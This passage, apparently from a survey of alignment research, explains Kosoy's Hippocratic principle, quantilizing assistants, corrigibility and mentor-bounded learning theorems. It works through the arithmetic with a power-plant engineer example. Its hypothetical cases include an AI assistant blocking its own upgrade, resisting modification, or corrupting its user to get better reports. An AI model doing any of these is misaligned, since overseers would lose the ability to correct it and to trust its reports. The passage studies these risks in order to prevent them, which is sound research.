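The assistant does not need to know q exactly. Corruption is one way of failing, so q is at most the probability of failure that she reports for the week. If she reports 0.1 percent and φ = 0.1, the chance of corruption under the assistant is at most 0.001/0.1, or 1 percent.

Shimi asked whether the idea was to keep about twice as much probability as one expects to be corrupt. Kosoy said it should be much more than twice. If φ were twice q, the bound would be 50 percent. In the example, φ is a hundred times q.

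### Why the forecast needs dates

If the engineer reported only her eventual chances and the assistant quantilized over the whole task, the bound on the probability of failure would be useless. Her own probability of failing is 90 percent, so with φ = 0.1 the bound would be 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Suppose that out of every 100 ways the project could go, 10 succeed, 70 end in an obvious explosion, and 20 end with the engineer wrongly convinced that the new boiler works. An assistant that selects for reported success will rule out the 70 explosions, leaving 30 courses, of which 20 are failures.

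She expects to fail eventually but not soon, so the assistant runs much less risk if it changes only what happens this week and leaves everything afterwards to her usual policy. When she reports a better prognosis on Sunday, she is probably uncorrupted, so the improvement is probably real.

Byrnes's first explanation of the protocol, in a reply to Kosoy's proposal, left out this use of the timeline. He imagined a user who is 99 percent sure of eventual success. She might eat a cannabis brownie, which would make her much more optimistic and much less likely to succeed. If she is well calibrated, she will do this at most 1 percent of the time. The AI draws five samples from her policy and follows the one it expects to make her most optimistic. This lowers her chances of success only if one of the five samples contains the brownie, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. In the other 95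 percent, the AI probably does something better than she would have done.

Kosoy agreed that this was about right, but pointed out that people usually want an AI's help with tasks where their own chance of success is low. Another problem with the example is that someone with a 99 percent chance of success can gain only one percentage point, while the bound allows her to lose four.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes applied the 99 percent figure to the near future. The user may be pessimistic about the task as a whole, but she gives herself a 99 percent chance of not failing in the next hour. Choosing the best of five samples raises the risk of a trap in that hour from 1 percent to at most 5 percent, and if her long-term prospects are poor, she has plenty to gain in return.

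A real user would need an hourly risk below 5 percent, because at that rate the chance of hitting a trap could reach 34 percent over an eight-hour day. Byrnes also gives a sample timeline in which the user has a 0.01 percent chance of failing in the next hour. If that held all day, the total risk from taking the best of five samples each hour would be at most 0.4 percent over the eight hours.

### When a manoeuvre is worth the risk

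Suppose the engineer's prognosis is 10 percent before the manoeuvre, and she will report 15 percent afterwards if she is uncorrupted. She is uncorrupted with a probability of at least 99 percent, so her true chance of success is at least

0.99 × 15% = 14.85%

This counts every corrupted outcome as a failure and is still well above 10 percent.

The assistant may be able to predict only her average report, with corrupted outcomes mixed in. In the worst case she is corrupted 1 percent of the time and then reports that success is certain. Those outcomes would contribute a full percentage point to the average of 15 percent, leaving 14 points of honest prognosis. In general,

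true chance of success ≥ average predicted report − q/φ

The manoeuvre is sure to help if the right-hand side is higher than her current prognosis. If no plan meets this condition, the assistant should delegate.

The same formula shows how hard to quantilize. With a smaller φ the assistant selects better-looking plans but accepts a higher risk of corruption. For the engineer's week, with q at 0.1 percent, the figures might be these:

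| φ | Average predicted report | Corruption at most | True success at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Of these, φ = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. With φ = 0.01 the reports would look even better, but the guarantee would be no better than if she worked alone.

The improvement comes from differences among the engineer's own plans. If she is calibrated, her prognosis a week from now must average about today's 10 percent, because otherwise she would already have revised it. But some of the ways her week could go end at 15 percent and others at 8, and the assistant selects one of the better ones. It can do this only where her choices affect the prognosis. If the prognosis depends entirely on whether a supplier delivers on time, all her plans have the same average result and the assistant has nothing to select.

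### Ten manoeuvres

If each manoeuvre carries a risk of at most 1 percent, ten carry a combined risk of at most 10 percent. Suppose the engineer's prognosis rises by five percentage points each time, from 10 percent to 60. If she reports 60 percent whenever she is uncorrupted, her true chance of success is at least 0.9 × 60 percent, or 54 percent. If 60 percent is the average across all her reports, corrupted or not, her true chance is at least 50 percent. Kosoy describes the process as gradually bending the user's trajectory towards success.

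Smaller gains would not be enough. If the average report rose by half a point with each manoeuvre, it would reach 15 percent after ten, but corruption could account for ten of those points. She would then be guaranteed only a 5 percent chance of success, half of what she started with. Over any series of manoeuvres, the total rise in the average report has to exceed the sum of the q/φ terms.

Her near-term risk also has to stay low. If she reports after the sixth manoeuvre that the boiler has a 2 percent chance of bursting next week, φ = 0.1 would allow a 20 percent chance of corruption. The assistant could use a larger φ, plan for a day instead of a week, or let her work alone until the danger has passed. Shorter manoeuvres alone do not lower the total risk, because seven days at a seventh of the weekly risk add up to the same amount. The guarantee also weakens over time. Even if the risk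 of corruption never rises above 1 percent a week, the probability that she has stayed uncorrupted might be as low as 37 percent after 100 weeks, so the assistant needs to make its gains early.

This argument compares the assistant with the engineer only at the end of each manoeuvre, but Kosoy's inequality applies at every moment T, including the Wednesday in between. A plan could leave the plant worse off on Wednesday and better off by Sunday, and step 4 would rank it by Sunday's report alone. The assistant could also reject any plan expected to lower the engineer's prognosis along the way, but it would have fewer plans to choose from. Kosoy's outline does not settle whether it should.

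### Only what the user might do

Shimi also objected that an AI which samples from the user's policy can take only the actions the user would take. He wondered whether Kosoy was assuming that the user might take any possible action.

Kosoy accepted the limitation in exchange for safety. She added that it hardly matters whether the user could take each individual action, because some sequences of actions are so unlikely that the quantilizer will never follow them. Suppose a brilliant repair takes twenty ordinary steps, and the engineer would take the right one with probability 1/2 each time. She would complete the repair by chance about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with φ = 0.1 would complete it at most once in 100,000.

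Her other reply was that quantilization is only an existence proof. A Hippocratic AI looks for the best policy of any kind that satisfies the inequality. If a quantilizer can satisfy it and do better than the user, then the best such policy must do at least as well as the quantilizer, and it might use quite different methods. For example, if the AI can assume that the user is roughly rational, it can infer what the user wants and go beyond what the user would have tried.

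*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview of her research programme, notes that when the world may contain traps, even coming close to the policy with the best average result is NP-hard, even with a small number of simple hypotheses. Quantilizing is easier in at least one case. Kosoy had shown that if the environment is a known Markov decision process, a computer can find the quantilizing policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

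### Repeated quantilization

Charlie Steiner, who also works on alignment, thought that repetition would ruin the safety bound. A quantilizer that makes one choice for the whole task can make no course of events more than 1/φ times as likely as it would be under the engineer, but one that chooses again each week can multiply the probability by up to 1/φ each time. With φ = 0.1, a course of events could be up to ten billion times as likely after ten weeks. Steiner feared that an AI much better than its user at judging consequences could pursue a distant goal of its own through a series of steps, each of which the user might well have taken.

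Kosoy answered that Steiner had misunderstood what the AI maximizes. In each manoeuvre, the AI aims only for a good evaluation from the user at the end of that manoeuvre. It does not set a long-term goal and then look for a route that stays close to the user's habits. Steiner agreed that he had misread her and his story no longer applied, but said the protocol now relies heavily on the user's estimates.

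The arithmetic supports both of them. The risk of corruption adds up from week to week instead of multiplying, because each week begins with a new report from an engineer who is probably uncorrupted, and the assistant is again limited by what she would do from there. The bound on that risk therefore doesn't include the ten-billionfold factor. But after the ten selected weeks, the plant may be in a state that she would have reached on her own about once in ten billion attempts, and the protocol still relies on her to judge that state correctly. That may be easy if the plant is just in unusually good repair, but it is harder if the plant now works in a way she has never seen.

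### What has to be true

Whenever the engineer is uncorrupted, the protocol needs her reports to be honest and calibrated, not just right on average. Suppose every plan gives her a 10 percent chance of success. After a tenth of the plans, an honest misunderstanding makes her report 15 percent, and after the rest she reports 9.4 percent, so her reports average 10 percent. But a quantilizer with φ = 0.1 will select exactly the plans she overrates, raising her prognosis to 15 percent while her chances stay the same. To rule this out, the protocol needs her to succeed 15 percent of the time when the assistant's selection leads her to report 15 percent. Steiner doubted that people are this reliable, and used chess as his example.

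The assistant also needs an accurate model of her. Let d be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event during the week. The assistant quantilizes from its model rather than from her actual policy, so the bound becomes

(q + d)/φ

With q at 0.1 percent, φ at 0.1 and d at 1 percent, this is 11 percent instead of 1 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent requires a d of 0.1 percent. A week at one command a minute is about 10,000 commands, so if the errors add up, the model can be wrong by only one part in ten million per command. Byrnes acknowledges that the AI's beliefs will not be exact, but says that an upper limit on the error is enough for the argument. He is more doubtful about how an AI could learn to predict so well. If the user is writing about AI alignment and is about to type a new idea, the AI must already have thought of that idea and worked out where it leads.

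Errors about the plant matter too. A plan that raises the engineer's prospects on average can still violate the inequality if it lowers them in one of the more likely universes, so the assistant must find out which universe it is in before using such a plan.

A third requirement is that no disaster is imminent. In her own example, Kosoy assumes that malign AI is not about to arrive. If the boiler had a 5 percent chance of bursting this week, φ = 0.1 would give a bound of 50 percent, so the protocol is least able to help when the user needs it most urgently.

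Like every quantilizer's bound, the bound on corruption relies on the assumption that a command has the same effect whoever types it. That assumption is reasonable for a command that opens a valve, but less so for one that puts a message on the engineer's screen. If she types a note that the boiler is sound, she learns nothing from it, but if the assistant types the same note, she may believe it. A plan that would be harmless if she carried it out could therefore corrupt her if the assistant did. To guard against this, she would at least need to know which of them had typed what.

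These conditions are demanding, but they require less of the user's actions than Kosoy's earlier protocols did. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she explains that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxes them. She considers the assumptions of HTDL weaker than those of her 2017 and 2019 theorems. An engineer who rarely does the best thing and occasionally does something terrible can use HTDL, as long as she can forecast how her work will turn out.

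HTDL remains a sketch, which Kosoy offered as an informal argument that a useful Hippocratic AI should be possible. No published theorem gives the conditions under which it satisfies the inequality, and no published experiment has tested it. Even with a proof, the assumptions would need checking. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this with computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is their birthday. In that overview, Kosoy instead proposes *Physicalist Superimitation*, an alignment protocol she designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them.

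## 2021 to 2026: objections, corrigibility and trust in a smarter agent

Charlie Steiner's worry about repeated quantilization was part of a broader objection he raised in September 2021. He was not sure he wanted an AI to satisfy the Hippocratic principle at all. To him, the principle seemed to let an AI reach superhuman results only through states that people recognise as good, ruling out any they would find weird, frightening or impossible to judge.

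### The chess objection

Chess programs beat people partly by playing good moves that look bad to many players. An AI that needs its user's approval at every step could not play them. Steiner noticed that the example might also support Kosoy, because someone could plausibly build a program that beats everyone in a given group of players while playing only moves the group would approve of.

Steiner's harder case was a move that a player approves of for the wrong reason. She might like it because it threatens a rook, while the program chose it for an effect fifteen moves later that she cannot foresee, so the game keeps pleasantly surprising her. Steiner thought such misjudgements are probably common in chess, because computers are so much stronger than people. If they were rare, a quantilizer would mostly select moves that she judges correctly. Outside chess, he imagined an AI that thinks it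 best to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. Its users ban frightening actions, so it looks for a way to turn off the stars that does not frighten them.

Kosoy answered the example of the stars with the quantilizer's bound, under which the AI will almost never turn off the stars if the user would almost never decide to do so on her own. The chess example needed a different answer, because it raises the question of why people who judge an AI by their own beliefs would trust one that is smarter than they are. Perhaps they are better at recognising good plans than at finding them, and can let the AI do the searching. But this does not cover Steiner's cases, in which people recognise plans badly. It also fits poorly with an AI that learns people's wishes from their behaviour, because such an AI has to assume that people are fairly good at finding plans.

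Kosoy preferred to assume that the user is good at both but lacks some of the AI's options and information. The missing information can be purely logical, such as the result of a long computation. If a player knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game, she knows that it is good, even if she cannot see why.

This widens the range of states that a user can recognise as good. Suppose a player thinks a sacrifice would leave her with a 20 percent chance of winning. She then learns that a program recommended it, and that players of her strength who followed such recommendations and finished the game alone won 90 percent of the time. Her honest forecast is now about 90 percent. She has to know that the move really came from that program, because a false account of how the AI found it would be a form of corruption. Exhaustive search is feasible only when few pieces are left, so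 she usually has to rely on a track record, which an engineer does not have for commands that could burst her only boiler.

Steiner agreed that missing information was the better model, but he would not want an AI to use it when inferring his values. An AI that attributes every mistake to missing information will misread mistakes caused by ordinary weakness. If the engineer at the power plant can see every gauge but reacts slowly at the end of a long shift, such an AI might conclude that she prefers to wait.

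Kosoy's reply does not answer the whole objection. A sacrifice that guarantees the program a win can still be a certain loss for the player if she has to finish the game herself. Because forecasts in Kosoy's protocol assume that the user will continue alone, knowing how the program found the move does not help. At the plant, the same rule excludes an efficient way of running the boiler that needs a correction every second. The engineer gives up some efficiency but is never left with a boiler that only the assistant can control.

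Kosoy conceded that the constraint limits an AI's performance. An AI that repeatedly steers towards positions the user likes, but would need luck to reach, would play much better than the user but worse than a program that just tries to win. It might therefore not be competitive with an unconstrained, unaligned AI, though she thought it might be good enough. It probably is for a task such as replacing a boiler. But Kosoy's example was building a defence against malign AI, and if that becomes a contest, the constrained side is at a disadvantage.

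### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility*, a concept MIRI introduced, usually means that an AI does not resist when its designers modify it or shut it down. A comment on *Simplifying Corrigibility* points out that the original 2015 paper also requires the AI not to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that most goals give an AI a reason to resist having them changed, because it usually achieves a goal better if it keeps pursuing it. An AI that has only partly learned the intended goal therefore has an incentive to avoid the rest of its training. Hudson proposes scoring each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates. Blocking an update then gains the AI nothing, because the score already assumes that the update does not happen. In tests with simple navigation puzzles and with language models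 writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody intervened.

In November 2021, Kosoy argued that the usual idea of corrigibility contains a paradox. Designers want to modify an AI mainly because they made mistakes when they built it. But if those mistakes were bad enough to give the AI the wrong goals, there is no reason to assume that its willingness to accept correction survived them. Designers can avoid this problem only by assuming that they got something right, so "corrigible" has no definite meaning until they specify which parts of the design they assume are free of error.

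Kosoy regarded the Hippocratic principle as one way to fill in that assumption. The AI's information about the user's policy and preferences has to be right, whether it comes from timelines, the user's choices or something else. This information may be incomplete, which is a good reason to upgrade the AI later. She claimed that a Hippocratic AI would not resist the upgrade, because it may resist only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless, not merely if resisting looks best on average.

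For example, the engineer wants to install a new version of the assistant. The present version thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the new one is faulty and would lower the plant's value by 0.3, and a 40 percent chance that it would raise it by 0.1. On average, blocking the upgrade looks worthwhile:

0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14

But blocking has an expected shortfall of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 compared with letting her go ahead. With a margin of 0.01, the assistant may block the upgrade only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the new version would not help. If the upgrade is beneficial and the assistant's information is reliable, the assistant should not become that sure.

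Kosoy gave the example of an agent that follows her timeline protocol and is about to receive a more sophisticated model of how human behaviour relates to human preferences. To resist this update, the agent would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do anyway and ends with the user reporting better prospects. Kosoy thought such a plan was very unlikely to exist.

One reader suggested a different reason to want corrigibility. Researchers might know how to build a few simple safety properties before they know what they want from alignment, and might study a slightly subhuman AI while they work that out. Kosoy doubted there would be time for this. She also considered corrigibility neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI could in theory resist some modifications and still always do the right thing, although she would treat resistance as an enormous warning sign. A perfectly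 corrigible AI could also cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting. Corrigibility offers a margin of error, so that approximately right goals are enough, but designers have to specify which errors it covers and how large they may be.

### When the information is wrong

Kosoy's argument allows the AI's information to be incomplete but not wrong, and a small change in the prior can make the difference. Suppose the engineer cares about the river, and the new version of the assistant would reduce output to discharge less hot water into it. In every universe the present assistant considers possible, she cares only about output. The upgrade makes things worse in all of these universes, so blocking it has no shortfall, and the inequality allows the assistant to stop her. Her attempt to install the upgrade should count as evidence about her wishes, but it doesn't make sense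 in any universe the assistant considers, so the assistant can only treat it as a mistake.

If universes in which she cares about the river instead have a probability of 5 percent, and the upgrade is worth 0.4 there, blocking it has an expected shortfall of 0.02. That is twice the permitted margin, even before the assistant learns anything from her behaviour. The principle therefore protects the engineer's ability to correct a belief that the assistant thinks is likely, but not one it is certain of.

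The same problem affects other designs in which an AI is uncertain about what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is not quite sure which colour that is. People can correct its belief about the colour but not its goal of making paperclips, because it has no uncertainty about that goal. The comment on *Simplifying Corrigibility* concludes more generally that an AI with an approximation of human values resists further refinement of those values unless the correct ones were among its candidates from the start.

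Kosoy's protocol has a second safeguard that does not depend on the engineer's values. The assistant quantilizes over what she might do, and she would rarely sabotage her own upgrade, so the quantilizer's bound makes the assistant unlikely to sabotage it either, whatever it believes about the river. This safeguard depends on an accurate model of her behaviour, but the assistant can test that model against what she does much more easily than it can test beliefs about what she values.

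### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had proposed a similar comparison in 2020. He called an AI *non-obstructive* with respect to a set S of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off by any of them:

for every goal P in S: V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off)

V_P is the value of the outcome according to goal P, assuming people act as they would if P were their goal. A rock is non-obstructive because it changes nothing. Turner sees corrigibility as a strategy for achieving non-obstruction. If people can correct an AI whenever it does something they dislike, they are unlikely to end up worse off for having it, whatever their goals are.

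Turner commented that the Hippocratic principle resembled his idea but used the human's beliefs instead of the AI's. Kosoy agreed that the two were similar, and replied that a Hippocratic AI has to be *continuously* non-obstructive for all the values and prior beliefs that the user could plausibly have, given what the AI knows. By "continuously" she meant that one can compare leaving the AI on with turning it off at any moment, not just at the start.

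Her argument about upgrades depends on that word. Suppose the plant is worth 0.70 when the engineer works alone, 0.80 with the present assistant and 0.90 with the new version. If the assistant blocks the upgrade, the plant stays at 0.80, which is still above 0.70. The March 2021 inequality therefore holds, unless the baseline includes the engineer getting a better assistant anyway. But at the moment of the upgrade, turning the old assistant off would let her install the new one, so leaving it on makes the plant worth 0.10 less.

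Turner's condition and Kosoy's also treat unlikely goals differently. Non-obstruction fully protects every goal in S and no goal outside it. If S included the goal of blowing up the plant, an assistant that prevented explosions would be obstructive, so somebody has to decide which goals S includes. Kosoy's inequality weights each goal by its probability, which avoids a sharp boundary but may give an engineer with unusual values very little protection.

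### Whether anybody can specify harm

A rule against doing harm seems to need a definition of harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no AI system can have a complete one. A list of harmful outcomes fails because harm depends on context, as when chemotherapy may be harmful for one patient and right for another. Predicting harm requires a standard for checking the predictions, and formally verified rules become outdated when people recognise new kinds of harm.

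Young then states the claim in terms of information theory. Let O be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the true classification is. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that some uncertainty always remains:

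I(O; I) < H(O)

In Young's example, people label 1,000 medical emergencies and disagree enough that the labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits. If a system's predictions account for 0.4 bits, they capture half the information about harm in those labels.

The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes most of the conclusion. Young reasons that if the true standard lies outside the specification, it must contain information that the specification lacks, but this does not follow. A regulator could define harm as a boiler pressure above 10 bar, and a programmer could copy the rule exactly, so the specification would contain all the information in the standard. The inequality holds for standards that nobody can write down in full. Harm may well be one of them, and Young's case of a doctor who must choose between five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient makes this plausible without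 the theorem.

Kosoy's principle avoids part of the problem because it requires only a comparison with the human acting alone. An assistant that delegates every command to the engineer does no worse than she would, even if its specification of harm contains no information. Once the assistant acts for itself, it needs to know something about what she values. It can learn from her, but Young argues that even unlimited demonstrations leave a gap because the concept of harm is itself ambiguous.

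The inequality limits what the assistant may do with an ambiguous concept. Suppose "harm" could mean three things to the engineer, each with a probability of one third, and a plan is good under two of these meanings but loses 0.06 under the third. Its expected shortfall is 0.02, so if the allowed margin is 0.01, the assistant has to find another plan or leave the decision to her. Ambiguity in the prior therefore makes the assistant less useful, and the assistant can still be dangerous if the prior omits a meaning that nobody thought of. If the engineer has no settled view herself, leaving the decision to her satisfies the principle but does not improve the decision.

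### When to trust an agent with other beliefs and values

Kosoy replied to Steiner that a person can reasonably trust an AI that has better information or more options. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) work out when such trust is reasonable. They study a human, the *principal*, who can let an AI, the *agent*, decide for her. They call this delegation, but Kosoy uses that word for the reverse, in which the AI hands a decision to the human. The agent may differ from the principal in its beliefs, its values and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

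They start with the most demanding kind of trust, where the principal would let the agent make any decision whatever. If the two share the same values and options, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the exact condition, which is *total trust*. For any quantity X and any number t, if the principal learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must then expect X to be at least t herself:

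E_principal[ X | E_agent(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t

An engineer who totally trusts her assistant would accept its forecasts about everything, including output and pressure. A player who trusts a chess program only about chess trusts it far less.

Their own theorem covers agents that may also have different values. The principal would trust such an agent with every decision only if, once she knew exactly what it believed and wanted, it would strictly prefer one option to another whenever she did. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the proof in an extended version of the paper. If the two would disagree about even one pair of options, one can construct a decision in which only that disagreement matters. Suppose that, on learning what her assistant believes and wants, the engineer would shut the boiler down while the assistant would keep it running. She could then face a choice between two plans.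 If the assistant has those beliefs and values, one plan shuts the boiler down and the other keeps it running; otherwise the plans are identical. Letting the assistant choose can only leave her worse off, so she cannot trust it with every decision. The proof needs a wide enough range of possible decisions, including constructed ones like this.

With a narrower range of decisions, much less agreement is enough. In one example, the principal will face a bet on rain at odds she does not yet know. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 percent, and she considers it far too cautious, because she believes rain is certain when it forecasts 60 and impossible when it forecasts 40. Whatever the odds turn out to be, she does at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing herself. But if she knew its forecast, she would want to overrule it at some odds.

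Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can take what is inside or leave it. She always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does. Over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices earn her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. An agent with different values can still be worth using if it has options the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this is true even of an agent that tries to minimise the principal's payoff, if its worst option is better for her than her own best. But some of the added options can be much worse for her, such as sophisticated manipulation.

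Their rule for such cases compares averages, so a large gain in one state of the world can offset a loss in another. Kosoy's use of the positive part prevents this when the two states belong to different universes. The shared keyboard also limits the assistant to commands the engineer could type, though it may find sequences of commands that she never would.

The theorem about universal trust concerns an agent that always chooses by its own beliefs and values. A Hippocratic AI works under a constraint and can return any decision to the user, so the theorem does not show that it needs nearly perfect values. But a designer who wants to remove the constraint and let the assistant decide everything would have to give it nearly perfect values.

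### The principle in Kosoy's later programme

Kosoy did not develop the principle into a larger theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, mentions it once. She writes that corrigibility is not an especially natural concept, which makes it hard to formalise and therefore hard to build. She is fairly pessimistic about approaches that depend on it, but says some weak versions might be feasible and gives the Hippocratic principle as an example. Her later notes on the overview list new work on bandits, bargaining between agents and the complexity of computations, but none on the principle.

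The overview does contain two related ideas. In one research direction, which Kosoy calls *expanding safety envelope*, the agent starts with a baseline policy or a set of actions known to be safe, and uses what it learns from them to find further safe actions. She would judge the agent against the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe this way, which is a higher standard than the user's own record. She expects that with a rich prior, an agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. The other idea is her criterion that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. This keeps the subjective viewpoint of the Hippocratic principle but drops the comparison with the user working alone.

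Physicalist Superimitation, the protocol Kosoy proposes in the overview, aims directly at that criterion. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify all the agents in it, using a mathematical measure of how well a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal. It would pick out the user by the close loop of cause and effect between them, for example when a person reads the AI's terminal while it watches them through a camera. It would infer the user's values from their policy, then choose whatever best serves those values on average across the hypotheses. It would learn only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would have no incentive to change them into someone easier to satisfy. Unlike a quantilizer, it would face no limit on its methods or the size of its impact, which Kosoy counts as an advantage.

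Kosoy has since renamed the protocol Computational Superimitation, and it is still informal. For some time its main obstacle was that its underlying theory could not represent values that treat running a computation as bad, even if the computation amounted to someone's suffering. She later reported a solution that seems satisfactory. The protocol still depends on inferring the user's values correctly. The Hippocratic principle would require an AI to do no worse than the human acting alone in any reasonably probable universe where its best guess about those values was wrong, but the basic version of Superimitation has no such requirement.

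## 2020 to 2026: theorems that hold a learner to its mentor's record

Kosoy expressed the Hippocratic principle as an inequality and sketched a protocol. Other researchers have proved similar guarantees, though none is about her inequality. Each theorem compares a learner with a mentor it can ask for help, and most also limit how often the learner has to ask. The first appeared in 2020, before Kosoy stated the principle.

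### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid disasters its designers never described, because nobody can list every way an assistant might wreck a power plant. The agent starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models, one of which must be true. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so the agent doesn't have to assume it will see the same situation twice.

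At each step, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β at 0.95, it ignores the least probable models, which together hold roughly 5 percent of its belief. With β closer to 1, it also accounts for less likely dangers.

Such an agent would try almost nothing new, so it leaves exploration to the mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were right. It delegates to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

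The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as somebody opening a certain valve while the boiler is hot. The agent's list has to include a twin of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until the valve opens and predicts zero reward forever after. Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and c the twin's prior probability divided by w. Then

probability that the agent is ever the first to open the valve ≤ (1 − β)/(c · w)

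While the valve stays shut, the true model and its twin make the same predictions, so no observation can make the twin less probable relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the agent never drops the twin. Opening the valve then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or delegates. The same argument applies to any event simple enough for a world-model to compute, and the designers don't need to know which event to worry about.

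As in Kosoy's inequality, the guarantee weakens as the prior probability of the true model falls. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which can make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over.

The agent is equally cautious about a new command whether it is lethal or brilliant. Once the mentor has tried the command, it has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. This matters if the engineer overrides the safety cut-out once a year without an accident. "A second override within a week" is still a new event, so the assistant will probably not be the first to cause it, but the yearly override doesn't show how frequent overrides can be before they become dangerous.

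Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent departs from its mentor's habits. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99 percent sure that they do not, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone.

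If a world-model can compute the observer's test, the safety theorem covers this event too, so with β close to 1, the agent will almost always have delegated the toss that convinces the observer. With coins this is harmless, and the agent earns more than its mentor. But an assistant might also bring a boiler to the point where an ordinary command from the engineer bursts it, unless reaching that point is itself a new event that the assistant avoids. The theorem would still hold because the engineer typed the last command, but Kosoy's inequality would be violated because it compares whole outcomes, regardless of who typed what.

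Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of delegating approaches zero, but they give no rate for either. The comparison of rewards does not account for how the agent got to its present position. The agent needs far too much computation to build unless its list of models is very simple.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

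Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, removed rewards. Their learner only tries to imitate its mentor, in a world that never resets. Its prior covers possible mentor policies and must include the true one. The world can work in any way, because an imitator doesn't have to predict it.

The imitator keeps the policies that are still plausible, using a rule that Bengio and colleagues later applied to theories of harm. The rule depends on a fraction α, and a smaller α keeps more policies. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor to act with the remaining probability.

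For example, suppose two policies remain. Under one, the engineer turns down the burners 70 percent of the time and waits otherwise, and under the other she does each 50 percent of the time.

| | First policy | Second policy | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn down the burners | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Wait | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Ask the engineer | | | 20% |

If one of the two is her true policy, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than she would. When it asks her, she may choose the same action, so an action can be at most 1.2 times as likely as if she had worked alone. These factors multiply from step to step, and the guarantee depends on the imitator's requests becoming rare.

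Let A be the number of actions, w the prior probability of the mentor's true policy, and θ the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ S, where S = A · (24/w + 12)/α³

The expected number of requests in t steps is at most (S · t²)^(1/3), which grows more slowly than t, so the imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps the true policy among its candidates at every step.

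The main theorem bounds how likely any event can become. Suppose an event has probability p over t steps if the mentor acts alone. Write G for S · t² and x for G/(27p). As long as the imitator keeps the true policy, the probability of the event under the imitator is at most

G / [ ln x − 3 · ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)) ]³

Adding α/w covers the case where the imitator drops the true policy. The theorem also requires every action to have the same effect whoever takes it.

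This limit is relative to the mentor's own risk p, and it covers every event without anyone having to specify which ones are bad. It is also very loose. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is below 100 percent only if p is smaller than about 1 in 10^345,000, so it offers no protection against a burst boiler that the engineer would cause in one year out of a hundred. It is useful mainly for things she would never do. If p is zero, the event can happen only if the imitator drops the true policy, which in this example has a probability of at most 1 percent.

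In practice the method can ask for help far less often than its bounds allow. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million policies that the employee might be following, and α was set to 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client quit. The theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would have been more than 10⁴², which would have allowed a request at every step.

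The simulation gave the imitator a list that contained the true policy, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement one of the main weaknesses of their results, because a computer model of a person will never be exact. It is also hard to choose α, since it should be a few orders of magnitude below w, and nobody knows w when the mentor is a real person.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

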